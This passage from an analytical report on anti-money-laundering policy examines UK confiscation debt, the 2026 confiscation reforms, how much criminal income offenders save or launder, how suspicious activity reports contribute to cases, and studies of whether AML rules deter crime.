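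In Britain, civil forfeiture should leave little uncollected debt, because the authorities have usually secured the cash or bank balance already. Part of the gap between what courts order and what is collected therefore comes from the value-based orders that British courts use after a conviction.

### The audits of 2013 and 2016

In 2013 the National Audit Office traced the orders made in 2012–13. The offenders' benefit from crime came to £1.6 billion, and the courts ordered them to pay £318 million. The agencies had collected £58.7 million of that by the end of the year, along with £74.8 million on older orders.

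The pattern was similar over the longer term. For every £100 of benefit that courts had identified since 1987, they had ordered offenders to pay about £13.50, and the agencies had collected about £6.50. Judges' reduction of orders to the available amount explains far more of the gap between benefit and collections than agencies' failure to collect. In one precious metals fraud, the judge put the benefit at over £1 billion but set the order at £20 million, much of it for assets believed to be hidden overseas. Three years later, the offender had paid £200,000.

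The audit became known for its estimate that the state confiscated 26p of every £100 of criminal proceeds. The auditors divided the £133 million collected by £52 billion, an official estimate of fraud losses that they used as a stand-in for all criminal income. Fraud losses can be much larger than fraudsters' gains, so the 26p figure is a poor measure of interception.

The findings about the confiscation process rest on better data. The process cost about £102 million a year to run. Courts made 6,392 confiscation orders in a year with 673,000 convictions, many of them for crimes with a financial element. Counting interest as part of the sum due, the agencies had collected 89 percent of the value of orders up to £1,000, but only 18 percent of the value of orders above £1 million.

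By 2016, the rate for the largest orders had risen to 22 percent. But the government had fully carried out only one of six recommendations that a parliamentary committee made in 2014, the one on stronger penalties for not paying. Use of restraint orders had fallen by 36 percent in four years.

| | 2013 audit | 2016 audit | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in the latest full year | £133m | £155m | £151m |
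| Total debt | £1,456m | £1,613m | £3,193m |
| Interest | £350m (24%) | £471m (29%) | £1,457m (46%) |
| Unpaid orders, without interest | £1,105m | £1,142m | £1,736m |
| Judged recoverable | £177m | £203m | £253m |

The debt has roughly doubled since the 2016 audit, and interest accounts for more than 60 percent of the increase. Annual collections have hardly changed in cash terms, so they have fallen after inflation.

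### The 2026 reform

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed the confiscation rules for England and Wales, and many of its provisions took effect on 29 June. Courts' principal objective is now to deprive defendants of their benefit "so far as within the defendant's means", and they must use their powers in the way that best serves that objective (7BR's *The Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026), a summary by a barristers' chambers). According to Red Lion Chambers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), one aim of the reform is to make orders reflect more accurately what the state can recover.

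Parliament also removed the two-year limit for completing confiscation proceedings after a conviction. *Change to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (Skudra, 2026) explains that the changes in force apply to every hearing from 29 June, including those in older cases.

Orders may still exceed what offenders hold, because an offender's "means" include tainted gifts, broadly things he has given away that the law still counts as available to him. Clare and Clifford report a Court of Appeal case from September 2026 in which the entire available amount consisted of such gifts. The court refused to reduce it to account for the offender's debts in Spain. In another early case, a judge used a new power to increase an order so that victims of a carbon credit fraud could receive compensation.

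The government also planned to let courts suspend orders with no realistic prospect of payment. That could cut the reported debt sharply without bringing in any money, so a lower total in future accounts would not by itself show that enforcement had improved. The accounts to March 2026 predate all these changes.

### How much of the debt is criminal money

The £3.2 billion debt may be money that criminals are keeping from the state, or money that courts have ordered them to pay but that they no longer have or never had. The 2026 accounts allow a rough division between the two. It assumes that none of the recoverable £253 million is in interest, hidden assets or cases where the offender is dead, deported or untraceable, since officials expect to recover little from those.

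| Part of the debt | Amount | Share | Is an offender keeping criminal money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | £1,457m | 46% | No, this is a charge for late payment |
| Recoverable | £253m | 8% | Possibly, but officials expect to collect it |
| Hidden assets | about £480m | 15% | The courts thought so |
| Offender dead, deported or untraceable | about £160m | 5% | Unknown |
| Everything else | about £830m | 26% | Sometimes, for example through gifts or complex ownership |

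The second reading is therefore right for at least 46 percent of the debt. At most 54 percent, about £1.7 billion, could be criminal money that offenders kept, and the courts' findings on hidden assets directly support that for only 15 percent.

A finding that an offender has hidden assets is good evidence that he once had the money, but not that he still has it. The National Audit Office's 2013 audit defined hidden assets as ones that had been shown to exist and that the offender had not proved were gone. An offender who spent the money without keeping receipts may be unable to prove it is gone.

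Some orders were also too high when they were made. In one fraud case, the judge based the order on a company's turnover instead of the VAT it had fraudulently claimed, and the appeal court cut the order by tens of millions of pounds. In another, investigators listed £1.6 million of property in Tanzania that did not exist. National Audit Office staff heard that old income targets had encouraged investigators and prosecutors to overestimate assets. In Civil Service World's *Home Office perm sec Mark Sedwill* (2016), a police chief also blamed "inflated" targets. Jabbar (2026), a solicitor, writes that the gap between orders and recoveries is not simply an enforcement problem.

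The largest debts best support the first reading. Auditors examined the top ten in 2016 and found that 41 percent of the £285 million outstanding related to assets that courts had ruled were hidden, and another 28 percent to assets that companies or other people owned or claimed. The agencies had identified or suspected £119 million of assets abroad. Much of the wealth in these cases probably existed, though some may have belonged to the people who claimed it. The agencies expected to collect only £15.5 million.

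Offenders jailed for not paying can get out by paying, but in 2012 only 2 percent paid in full after a court imposed the extra sentence. The others either had nothing left or preferred prison to giving up what they had. The 2 percent figure doesn't show which, because offenders who could pay easily had probably done so before the court imposed the extra sentence.

Better collection would raise the interception rate only modestly. If the authorities had collected everything courts ordered in the year to March 2026, instead of £150.9 million, total recoveries would have been about £560 million, or 2.6 percent of the Home Office's £21.9 billion estimate of criminal proceeds. The actual rate was 1.6 percent.

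## How much criminal income is spent and how much is laundered

Courts can collect only from what offenders still own, and many offenders spend most of their criminal income soon after they earn it. They spend some of it on supplies, helpers and the next crime, and some on rent, food and nights out. They save the rest in cash or launder it into houses, businesses and bank balances. Direct evidence on this split is scarce, but it suggests that most offenders save little and a small minority save a great deal.

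### Who gets the money

Around 1990, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh gained access to a Chicago gang that sold crack cocaine, and later to four years of its accounts. In the third year, the gang took in $32,000 a month. It spent $14,000 on cocaine, fees to its parent organisation, hired fighters, weapons and other costs, and $9,500 on wages. The leader kept the remaining $8,500. UNODC took these figures from the book *Freakonomics*.

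The parent organisation, the Black Disciples, had about a hundred gangs like this one. UNODC estimated what its members earned in a year:

| | People | Income per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leadership | 20 | $500,000 | $10.0 million |
| Gang leaders | 100 | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| Officers | 300 | $8,400 | $2.5 million |
| Street sellers | 5,000 | $1,800 | $9.0 million |

UNODC assumed that people needed about $20,000 a year to live on and that anything above this was available for laundering. Only the top 120 people, 2.2 percent of the total, earned that much, but they earned so much more that 56 percent of the organisation's pay was available for laundering. The estimate of the leadership's income may be too high. If a hundred gangs had each paid the leadership the $5,000 a month shown in the accounts, it would have received $6 million a year, which would lower the share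 to 49 percent. The street sellers, most of whom also had legal jobs, made less per hour than the minimum wage and had almost nothing to launder.

The international drug trade also spreads its revenue among many people. According to Policing Insight, a magazine for police professionals, 70 to 80 percent of that revenue goes to wholesale and street dealers in destination countries such as Britain and the United States.

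Offenders also put roughly a third of their illicit profits into further crime, according to Taylor, who cites the Home Office's 2026 study of criminal proceeds in England and Wales. That third seems to be a share of revenue, not profit, since the £6 billion that offenders invested in drugs and other organised crime was 36 percent of the revenue from those crimes. If Taylor's figure comes from this calculation, much of the "reinvestment" is ordinary business costs, such as the cocaine a dealer buys to resell, and the dealer's supplier may still save that money.

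### How UNODC divided cocaine profits

UNODC applied the same reasoning to the whole cocaine trade in 2009. For each large market, it estimated how many people sold cocaine and how unequally they shared the profits. It then added up their earnings above a threshold for living expenses, about $41,300 in the United States.

Nobody had a list of dealers' incomes, so UNODC used the sizes of cocaine seizures to estimate how profits were divided among them. For example, if the largest 1 percent of wholesale seizures contained half of the cocaine seized at that level, UNODC would assume that the top 1 percent of wholesalers made half of the wholesale profits.

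This assumption has a large effect, as a comparison with equal incomes shows:

| | Sellers | Average profit | Available if all earned the same | Available on UNODC's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US retail | 680,000 | $38,400 | 0% | 51% |
| US wholesale | 76,000 | $45,300 | 9% | 83% |
| UK retail | 127,000 | $54,700 | 44% | 57% |
| UK wholesale | 24,400 | $56,700 | 46% | 89% |

The average American retailer earned less than the threshold, so if all retailers had earned the same amount, none would have had money to launder. Under UNODC's distribution of earnings, however, 24 percent earned more than the threshold, and together they had $13.2 billion available to launder.

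UNODC estimated that 92 percent of wholesale gross profits worldwide were available for laundering, but only 46 percent of retail gross profits. Retail profits were larger, at $54 billion compared with $30 billion for wholesale, so the two levels contributed similar amounts, about $25 billion from retail and $28 billion from wholesale. Across both levels, 62 percent of gross profits were available for laundering.

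The result also depends on the number of sellers, which is uncertain. UNODC estimated that there were 757,000 American cocaine traffickers by assuming that the police arrest the same share of traffickers as of recent users, 12.4 percent a year. It gave reasons why the true share could be higher or lower. If it were twice as high, there would be half as many traffickers, and retailers would make about $77,000 on average. In that case, 46 percent of their profits would be available for laundering even if they all earned the same. Jonathan Caulkins, an expert on the American cocaine market, put the number of traffickers at a million or more. With a million, the average retail profit would be about $29,000.

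The threshold may matter even more. American retailers who earned more than $41,300 had an average of about $81,000 each left over, and they could easily have spent much of that on cars and holidays. If each had spent another $40,000 a year, the share of retail profits available for laundering could have fallen from 51 percent to as little as 26 percent. Levi and Reuter's view that only high-level dealers need launderers, and that these dealers receive at most a quarter of drug revenue, also implies a much smaller share than UNODC's.

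The wholesale figure could be too high for a different reason. A large shipment may belong to a group whose members divide the profit, so wholesalers' incomes may be less unequal than the sizes of seizures. UNODC's percentages are therefore safer to treat as rough upper limits on what cocaine sellers launder. The true share could exceed them if street sellers who live on legal wages save their drug money.

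### What offenders buy

Police files give more direct evidence. For *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?* (2014), Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg examined 150 Dutch investigations into organised crime, which researchers had collected between 1996 and 2011. They used wiretaps, witness statements and seized accounts as well as confiscation records, so they could include assets that the state never took. They found 1,196 assets, all property or companies, in 124 of the cases. The median was five per case, even though each case covered a whole criminal network. The other 26 cases had no known assets of this kind or too little information.

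The offenders' purchases were mostly ordinary. In cases involving drugs, people smuggling, human trafficking or arms, 45 percent of the properties they bought were residential, ranging from modest homes to luxury villas. The companies were typically shops, wholesalers, bars, restaurants, transport firms and brothels. Few cases involved bonds or shares in listed companies. Most offenders invested in the country where they lived or the one they came from.

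One family network that smuggled people to England owned four houses, two shops and some land in Turkey. It ran the smuggling from its bar and restaurant in the Netherlands and its restaurant in England. In the files, 53 percent of all the companies were linked to criminal activity, so money that offenders put into the legal economy often also supported further crime.

Earlier work by the Dutch criminologist Petrus van Duyne reached similar conclusions. He used police files on 52 cases, each with estimated criminal earnings of at least €450,000, and a Dutch database of seized assets. According to Kruisbergen and colleagues, he found that offenders spent conspicuously, that homes were an important part of their property, and that their investments gave them little influence over Dutch society. They report that studies of 149 Canadian cases and 367 Spanish court cases, most of them about drugs,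 also found homes to be important.

Newer studies cover a wider range of offenders. *Money talks* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 large Dutch investigations into crimes ranging from offline drug smuggling to cybercrime. According to a summary on the Dutch legal site Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl, it found no major differences in how the offenders spent and invested their money. Nazzari (2023) analysed 348 Italian money laundering investigations from 2016 to 2022 and found that Italian mafias mainly moved their money into the legal economy, while foreign groups preferred schemes outside the traditional financial system. Both tended to keep their investments close when they laundered money abroad.

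These findings don't show what share of their income offenders save. The 2014 study counted assets without valuing them, so a small flat and a hotel each count as one. It also left out cash, bank deposits and everything offenders consumed, and it used cases chosen for their variety and richness of information. Nazzari's sample contains only people whom the police were already investigating for laundering, so it would rarely include offenders who spent everything they earned.

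Kruisbergen and colleagues found plenty of extravagant spending in the Dutch files, but in various cases the offenders earned enough to buy expensive cars and boats and still invest in property and businesses. R. T. Naylor, who writes on the economics of crime, has argued instead that offenders face such a high risk of arrest or seizure that they spend their profits rather than invest them.

### What could still be seized

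The denominator of most interception rates includes money that offenders have already spent, which lowers the rates even though the state can no longer seize that money from them.

Suppose offenders in one country earn 1,000 million a year for ten years. Each year they pay 300 million to suppliers abroad, spend 500 million on living expenses and save 200 million. They never sell the assets they have saved, and the value of those assets doesn't change. The police take 10 million a year, all of it from savings.

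| Over ten years | Amount | Share the police took |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal income | 10,000 million | 1% |
| Savings | 2,000 million | 5% |

The police took 1 percent of what offenders earned, which was 5 percent of what they saved. If the police had taken nothing until the end of the decade and then seized all the offenders' assets in the country, they would have had 2,000 million, or 20 percent of the income. On these assumptions, the police could have intercepted all of the income only by taking it before offenders could spend it.

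The seizure rate for savings is higher only if both figures cover the same period. In the tenth year alone, the police took 0.5 percent of the roughly 1,900 million that offenders held. The police may still seize an asset later if they miss it this year, so the 5 percent figure is a better guide to how much of their savings offenders eventually lose.

British authorities recovered about 2.2 percent of estimated criminal profit in the year to March 2026. If offenders saved 62 percent of that profit, the share of cocaine profits that UNODC estimated was available for laundering, the authorities recovered 3.5 percent of the savings. If offenders saved a quarter, the authorities recovered 8.7 percent. They would have recovered half of the savings only if offenders had saved about 4 percent of their profits. These shares of savings are somewhat too high, because the authorities also seize cash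 that offenders would soon have spent.

Early spending may also explain part of the gap between what courts order and what offenders pay, especially where courts count everything an offender gained. In another study, Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg followed 102 convicted Dutch offenders from the prosecutors' claims to the sums finally paid. According to *Explaining attrition*, Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's summary of that study, an important reason for the gap was how law and practice defined criminal profit.

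### Offenders who accumulate wealth

Spending does much less to explain low interception rates among the richest offenders. If the state takes 1 percent of cocaine retailers' profits, and retailers save the 46 percent of profits that UNODC thought they could, the state's take equals 2.2 percent of their savings. For wholesalers, who would save 92 percent, the rate rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. UNODC estimated that about 1,200 of Britain's 24,400 cocaine wholesalers earned more than the threshold. They had an average of about $1 million to spare in 2009. Even if they lived very well, many would have had money left to invest.

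Some fraudsters accumulate a great deal too. Fraud and money laundering cases made up a quarter of the Dutch cases with known assets, but almost half of the assets. A few of the offenders were established businesspeople without criminal records. In one scheme, senior people in the property industry took many millions from their employers.

Corrupt officials can hold even larger fortunes. Taylor reports that grand corruption cases accounted for £590.3 million of the £1.1 billion that British authorities froze or seized in the year to March 2026, although a few large cases could explain that total.

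Rich offenders are the people AML rules are mainly meant to reach, and many of them use launderers. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Finance* (2026) notes that many organised crime groups outsource their laundering to dedicated networks, partly because the process is complex. The Home Office plans to recruit 500 officers to track dirty money, and wants its new investigators to concentrate on "kingpins". That makes sense, because rich offenders hold most of the money that the state could still take. For the same reason, defenders of the rules cannot explain the low rates by pointing to street dealers who spend everything they earn. If the rules worked well against rich offenders, the authorities should recover a much larger share of those offenders' savings than of criminal income in general. There seems to be no published estimate of what rich offenders save, so nobody can yet calculate that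 share.

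## How money-laundering cases begin

Interception rates don't show how much of the recovered money the authorities found through banks' reports. Most cases seem to begin with the predicate offence. In Britain, though, banks have alerted the police to hundreds of cases a year that nobody seems to have been investigating.

### What a report can contribute

If the police had never heard of the dealer in the opening example until the bank reported his partner's account, the report would have started the case. Without it, he might have gone on selling drugs for years. If an informant had already named him and detectives found the report while looking into his associates, it would have supported an open case. They might have convicted him without it, with more work or on weaker evidence. Investigators could also use the report only after the conviction, to find an account for the confiscation hearing.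 It would then affect only how much he loses.

Official counts seldom separate reports that start investigations from reports that only assist them. GAO's survey of American investigators, which covered 2015 to 2018, counted the two together. It also found that 72 percent of respondents had used reports in existing investigations, Judge and Kashyap write. An agent who looked up a suspect after an informant named him could give the same answer as one whose case began with a report.

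Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service reported in 2023 that in more than 83 percent of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years, the main subject had a related filing. These filings can include the routine reports banks must send about large cash transactions, so a restaurant owner might have dozens on file before anyone suspected him. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a filing prompted the investigation.

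Secrecy makes better counts difficult. American law restricts what investigators may disclose about their use of the reports. In Britain, the source of intelligence from reports can be removed before it reaches investigators, so they may not know that a bank supplied it, according to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), a progress report on the government's strategy. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) distinguishes between starting investigations and informing existing ones, but it is a collection of successful examples, so it can't show how common either role is.

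### Starting from the crime

In *The Tenuous Relationship between the Fight against Money Laundering*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2003) examined American laundering prosecutions in the 1990s. The law defined laundering so broadly that prosecutors could charge many kinds of offender with it. In practice, they charged people the police had already found, typically through victims' complaints in fraud cases and undercover work in drug cases. Laundering prosecutions therefore tended to follow the same pattern as the detection of the underlying crimes.

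Cuéllar accepted that suspicious activity reports probably helped identify drug money entering banks. But he thought the system did little to detect crimes in a new way, or to reach the leaders of criminal networks and the people who launder money for others.

Federal court figures from the period fit this account only partly. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 18,500 defendants charged with laundering between 1994 and 2001. Laundering was the most serious charge for 10,610 of them, or 57 percent. About 60 percent of the laundering and racketeering offences prosecuted involved an underlying property offence, such as fraud or embezzlement, and only 17 percent involved drug trafficking.

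These figures could be consistent with Cuéllar's finding that prosecutors often added laundering charges in minor drug cases. Most of the bureau's figures classify defendants by their most serious charge, and if this breakdown does too, it leaves out dealers for whom laundering was the lesser charge. The figures are also compatible with his main point, because fraud and embezzlement have victims who can go to the police.

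FATF's country evaluations assess each country's use of financial intelligence as a separate outcome. Egmont Group's *A Horizontal Analysis of IO.2, IO.6, R.29 & R.40* (2026), a study for a regional group of 23 European FIUs, covers this outcome among other subjects. A good grade for using intelligence doesn't show how many cases the intelligence started. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that carries out similar evaluations, found that too few reports in Azerbaijan led to investigations and eventually to prosecutions, according to AMLP Forum's *MONEYVAL publishes fifth round mutual evaluation report on Azerbaijan*. That finding covers one country and doesn't give the number of cases.

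Recent British figures suggest that confiscation still mostly follows ordinary criminal cases. Courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland made 3,490 confiscation orders in the year to March 2026. *Proceeds of crime denied* lists a drug crime as the primary offence in 2,388 of them, fraud in 552 and laundering in 137. The laundering cases made up 4 percent of the orders and 8 percent of their value.

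AML reports probably matter more in forfeiture, where laundering accounts for just over half of the year's total and a case can be entirely about a suspicious bank balance.

### Laundering as an extra charge

In 2024, courts in England and Wales recorded 3,756 convictions for money laundering. Laundering was the principal offence, meaning the one with the heaviest sentence, in 1,036 of them. In the other 2,720, or 72 percent, another offence carried the heaviest sentence. For example, if a dealer receives eight years for supplying drugs and two for laundering, drug supply is the principal offence.

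This is weaker evidence about how cases begin than it may appear. The total counts offences, not offenders, so one person convicted of three laundering offences adds three to it. If one of them is his principal offence, the other two accompany another laundering offence rather than a different kind of crime. Sentence length also doesn't show which crime the police discovered first. If a bank's report had led them to the dealer's drugs, supplying drugs would still be the principal offence.

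The number of laundering convictions also depends on what prosecutors choose to charge. In the year to March 2023, Northern Ireland had 107 convictions with laundering as the principal offence and Scotland had 60, though Scotland has almost three times as many people. Differences in those choices could explain much of the gap.

### What investigators recorded

Home Office analysts have tried to measure how much SARs contribute to asset recovery. They used the Joint Asset Recovery Database, in which agencies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland record the assets they freeze and the orders they obtain. Investigators can tick a box to record that a SAR of any kind helped. In the year to March 2023, cases with a tick accounted for £230.4 million, or 36 percent, of the assets denied to suspected criminals.

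The share was only half as large for final court orders. Reports assisted with £51.6 million of confiscation and forfeiture orders that year, or 18 percent. Because each confiscation order requires a conviction, the analysts inferred that reports had helped with at least 73 convictions, or with recovering assets after them. Courts now make about 3,500 confiscation orders a year, so 73 would be roughly 2 percent of the current total. Even if investigators had forgotten to tick the box in four cases out of five, reports would have assisted in only about a tenth of confiscation cases.

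The fall from 36 percent to 18 percent has several possible explanations. Many orders concern crimes from years earlier, and investigators may have forgotten by the time of the order that a report helped. Reports may also be most useful for freezing bank accounts, whereas courts can confiscate a drug dealer's assets that were never frozen. Another possibility, less favourable to the AML regime, is that more of the money frozen after a report eventually goes back to its owner. The two totals don't show which of these explanations is right, because they cover different cases.

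The Home Office considers its figures minimums, since investigators may not know about a report, may forget it, or may be unsure how much help counts as assistance. The £230.4 million is therefore probably too low a total for cases in which reports played some part. But a tick can mean that a report started the case or only that it supplied an address detectives would soon have found anyway, so the figure could be far higher than the amount the police would have missed without reports.

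### Asking permission to move money

Some SARs are also requests for consent. A bank that suspects the money in an account is criminal could commit a laundering offence by paying it out, so it can first ask the FIU for a "defence against money laundering". Regulation Tomorrow's *UKFIU publishes best practice guidance regarding SARs regime* (2025) traces these requests to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002.

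The unit, part of the National Crime Agency, has seven working days to decide. If it refuses consent, the transaction stays on hold for a further period while investigators look into it, and they can ask a court to extend that period or freeze the money. AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet* describes a case in which a financial institution wanted to end its relationship with a business customer after a £50,000 transfer linked to fraud. The unit refused consent and alerted the police, who uncovered a larger fraud network.

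The unit received 57,081 consent requests in the year to March 2024 and refused 2,881, about 5 percent, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. The requests led to £240.1 million of assets being denied that year, down from £272.6 million the year before. About a fifth of the £240.1 million came from cases in which the unit had granted consent, since the police can still act afterwards.

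These requests provide the best British evidence that reports start cases. In 1,804 of the refused cases, the unit knew of no previous or current investigation. The authorities later froze or forfeited £121.1 million in 976 of these cases. They took another £32.2 million in cases where the unit had granted consent and again knew of no investigation. The two sums make up 64 percent of the assets denied after consent requests.

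Some of these cases may have started elsewhere, because the unit may not know about every investigation and a bank sometimes becomes suspicious because a fraud victim complained. Refusals with no known investigation rose by 61 percent in a year, which the National Crime Agency attributes to better reports and better selection. But the authorities denied about £121 million in such cases each year, so the average refusal involved much less money in the second year.

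A few large cases can change the yearly total substantially. Of the 1,797 refused requests that led to immediate action in the year to March 2024, 54 involved more than £500,000 each and together accounted for half the value. The total value fell from the year before almost entirely because there were two cases worth between £5 million and £10 million instead of seven. In the year to March 2025, assets denied through consent requests rose by 59 percent to £382.6 million, though the number of requests rose by only 1 percent (Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026)). A single request accounted for more than £103 million of the total, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Without it, the increase would have been about 16 percent.

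### Why the two British totals disagree

In the year to March 2023, consent requests apparently led to more assets denied than all SARs combined, even though consent requests are a type of SAR.

| | Home Office analysis | FIU's count |
|---|---|---|
| Reports included | SARs of any kind | Consent requests only |
| How officials know | Investigators tick a box | Agencies tell the unit what they did |
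| Legal powers included | Proceeds of Crime Act | That act, police evidence law and agencies' own powers |
| Assets denied, year to March 2023 | £230.4 million | £272.6 million |

The Home Office attributes the difference to the wider range of powers in the FIU's count. Missing ticks in the database probably contribute too, because it relies on investigators to remember the report, whereas the FIU asks agencies about each consent decision. Adding the two figures could count the same frozen account twice. Some of the £272.6 million lies outside the database's total of about £640 million, so the ratio of the two, 43 percent, is not a share of that total.

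### How much of the recovered money to credit to AML rules

British authorities recovered 1.6 percent of estimated criminal proceeds in the year to March 2026. If reports assisted with 18 percent of the money recovered, the share for court orders three years earlier, those recoveries would equal about 0.3 percent of estimated proceeds. At 36 percent, the share for assets denied, they would equal about 0.6 percent. The police would have recovered some of this money without the reports, so the amount recovered because of the reports could be smaller.

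But the rules require banks to keep records as well as file reports. A drug case that starts with an informant may depend on those records to link the dealer to a house, even if no bank ever suspected him. The Home Office's tick-box would miss that contribution. The share of recoveries that AML rules add could therefore be higher or lower than 18 percent, leaving aside any crime they deter.

A report is most useful when the police have no other way to learn of a crime. Fraud victims can complain, and although drug buyers rarely do, the police can use informants and undercover officers. In bribery cases the police often have none of these sources, because both parties want to keep the bribe secret and the public doesn't know that it has lost anything. A bank that asks how an official on a modest salary came to own an expensive flat may be the first outsider to notice. A bank may also be the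 first to notice a professional who launders money for others without handling the drugs or meeting the fraud victims.

There is little sign that the system often works this way for corruption. Corruption accounted for about 3 percent of the requests for information that the British FIU received from abroad in each of the two years to March 2024, and 2 percent of those it sent abroad on behalf of British investigators. These shares count requests between countries, so they don't show how cases began, and one corruption case can involve far more money than hundreds of frauds. The £121.1 million denied in cases with no known investigation covers all crimes, so it could include a few corruption cases or consist mostly of frauds whose victims would have gone to the police anyway.

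## Whether the rules deter crime or move it elsewhere

Researchers test whether AML rules prevent crime by comparing places with strict and lax rules, or the same places before and after the rules tighten. They have found effects on banks and payments, but hardly any on crime.

Effects on banks are easy to mistake for effects on crime. Suppose a new rule leads the bank in the opening example to close the account of the dealer's partner. The bank loses the same deposits whether the dealer gives up dealing, keeps his takings in cash, or finds another bank.

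| The dealer's response | Crime | Criminal money in banks | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up dealing | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Keeps his takings in cash | No change | Falls | Criminals hold or spend more cash |
| Uses another bank, country or method | No change | May not fall at all | Money turns up in the new place |

Even the first response reduces crime only if nobody takes over his customers.

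### Comparing crime across countries

Ferwerda tested his theoretical model on 17 developed countries. He and a colleague read the official evaluations of the countries' AML systems and scored each system from 0 to 5 on each of FATF's forty recommendations. He grouped the scores into four policy areas and compared them with the total crime that police recorded.

| Area of policy | Stricter policy went with | t-value |
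|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and confiscation powers | Less crime | −1.19 |
| Duties of banks and other firms | Less crime | −0.45 |
| FIUs, supervisors and other institutions | Slightly more crime | 0.02 |
| International cooperation | Less crime | −2.33 |

Only international cooperation has a t-value at least 2 away from zero, the threshold researchers usually require before they rule out chance. Ferwerda concluded that anti-money-laundering policy can reduce crime, especially through such cooperation.

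This evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If none of the four areas had an effect, and the tests were independent, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one would pass its test. Each country also had a single policy score for the whole period, so Ferwerda could not check whether crime fell after a country tightened its rules. The only other factor he accounted for was income per head, but countries that cooperate well with foreign police may differ in many other ways, including how their own police record crime. The duties of banks and other firms, which account for most of the cost of the rules, showed no clear relationship with crime.

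Alberto Chong and Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes made a similar comparison of countries in 2015, but looked at laundering instead of crime. Countries with stricter laundering regulations had less laundering, according to the summary of their study in *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). Such a study has to rely on indirect measures of laundering, and less laundering doesn't necessarily mean less crime, as Haak's model showed.

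Wealth also complicates any comparison of crime between countries that comply more and less with FATF's standards. Fracassi and colleagues find that richer countries comply much better. Rich countries also tend to have less crime, and probably would even if compliance made no difference.

To avoid this problem, Fracassi and colleagues used the timetable of FATF's evaluations. FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years, in an order it sets at the start of the round and largely repeats from the round before. Governments make most of their improvements when they are evaluated. On a scale from 1 to 4, average compliance rises by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an evaluation report, but by only 0.07 points in the seven or so years before the next one. The researchers matched each country under evaluation with five others of similar income, population and earlier compliance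 that were not under evaluation at the time, and followed both groups from two years before the report to four years after it.

Detected laundering cases rose by 31 percent relative to the matched countries. (An abstract for another version of the paper gives 37 percent.) Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable change in fraud, bribery, corruption or human trafficking, in the retail prices of heroin and cocaine, or in overdoses and drug treatment. In Pol's terms, the evaluations increased an output but did not visibly change outcomes.

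The researchers warn against reading this as proof that the rules fail. Better detection can increase recorded fraud while deterrence reduces actual fraud, and the two effects may cancel out. Four years may also be too short for criminals to adapt. The detection problem matters less for drug prices and overdoses, which don't rise merely because investigators find more cases. But if Levi and Reuter are right that launderers' fees have little effect on drug prices, any change would be very hard to see in these data.

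The study also tests only a modest change, an improvement of about 0.4 points on a four-point scale, so it can't show how much crime there would be without any AML rules. Comparing countries can't easily show that now, because almost every country has such rules. FATF and its regional partners assessed 194 jurisdictions in the latest round.

### Crime in American counties

American regulators became much tougher on banks in 2012, which allows a comparison within one country. That December, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over laundering charges. The share of AML enforcement actions that included a fine rose from about half between 2002 and 2011 to about 90 percent between 2012 and 2015.

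The same national rules applied everywhere but were a heavier burden in places with more drug money. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) therefore compared counties that the White House had designated as major drug trafficking areas with all other counties, from 2010 to 2016. It found no noticeable difference in how crime changed after 2012. Its estimates and t-values also imply a range of possible effects for each type of crime, which shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

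| Crimes known to the police | Estimated change in trafficking counties, relative to others | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | +0.4% | −9% to +10% |
| Robbery | +1.4% | −4% to +7% |
| Property crime | −0.3% | −7% to +6% |
| Burglary | −4.5% | −10% to +1% |
| Vehicle theft | +3.7% | −3% to +10% |

Of the eight categories of crime that Ağca and colleagues tested, burglary came closest to showing a real fall, but chance would produce about one result this strong in eight tests.

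These figures make a large effect on robbery or property crime unlikely. The study did not cover drug dealing, fraud or bribery, which AML rules are mainly meant to reduce. The comparison would also miss any effect that was the same in both groups of counties, such as a 5 percent cut in crime everywhere from tougher enforcement.

### Whether criminal money left the banks

The best evidence that rules can push drug money out of banks comes from Colombia, which introduced a system called SARLAFT in 2008 to control the flow of drug money into its financial sector. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) compares municipalities that had a lot of drug trafficking to others, and finds that bank deposits fell in the trafficking municipalities after the reform.

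The reform also affected people who had nothing to do with drugs, because banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere. In a 2020 version of the study, Slutzky and colleagues found that employment and the number of firms fell as a result, and that small firms borrowing from these banks lost sales and invested less.

The main Colombian finding is a fall in deposits measured across whole municipalities. Fracassi and colleagues describe it as a fall in deposits by criminals, which is plausible, but some honest customers may have left too, for example because they could not document their income. Traffickers may also have sold as much cocaine as before and kept the proceeds in cash. A fall in deposits therefore fits either of the first two rows of the table at the start of this section.

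By contrast, total deposits in the American trafficking counties rose by 2 to 2.6 percent relative to other counties after 2012. If drug money left American banks, other deposits more than replaced it.

### Movement to other banks and businesses

The American total does not show the shift from small banks to large ones. Compliance has large fixed costs, so it burdens small banks most. Ağca and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AML costs were 0.83 percent of assets at small banks and 0.08 percent at large ones. After 2012, small banks reduced their branches in the trafficking counties by almost 3 percent relative to other counties. Large banks expanded there, and the total number of branches hardly changed. Deposits also shifted towards large banks.

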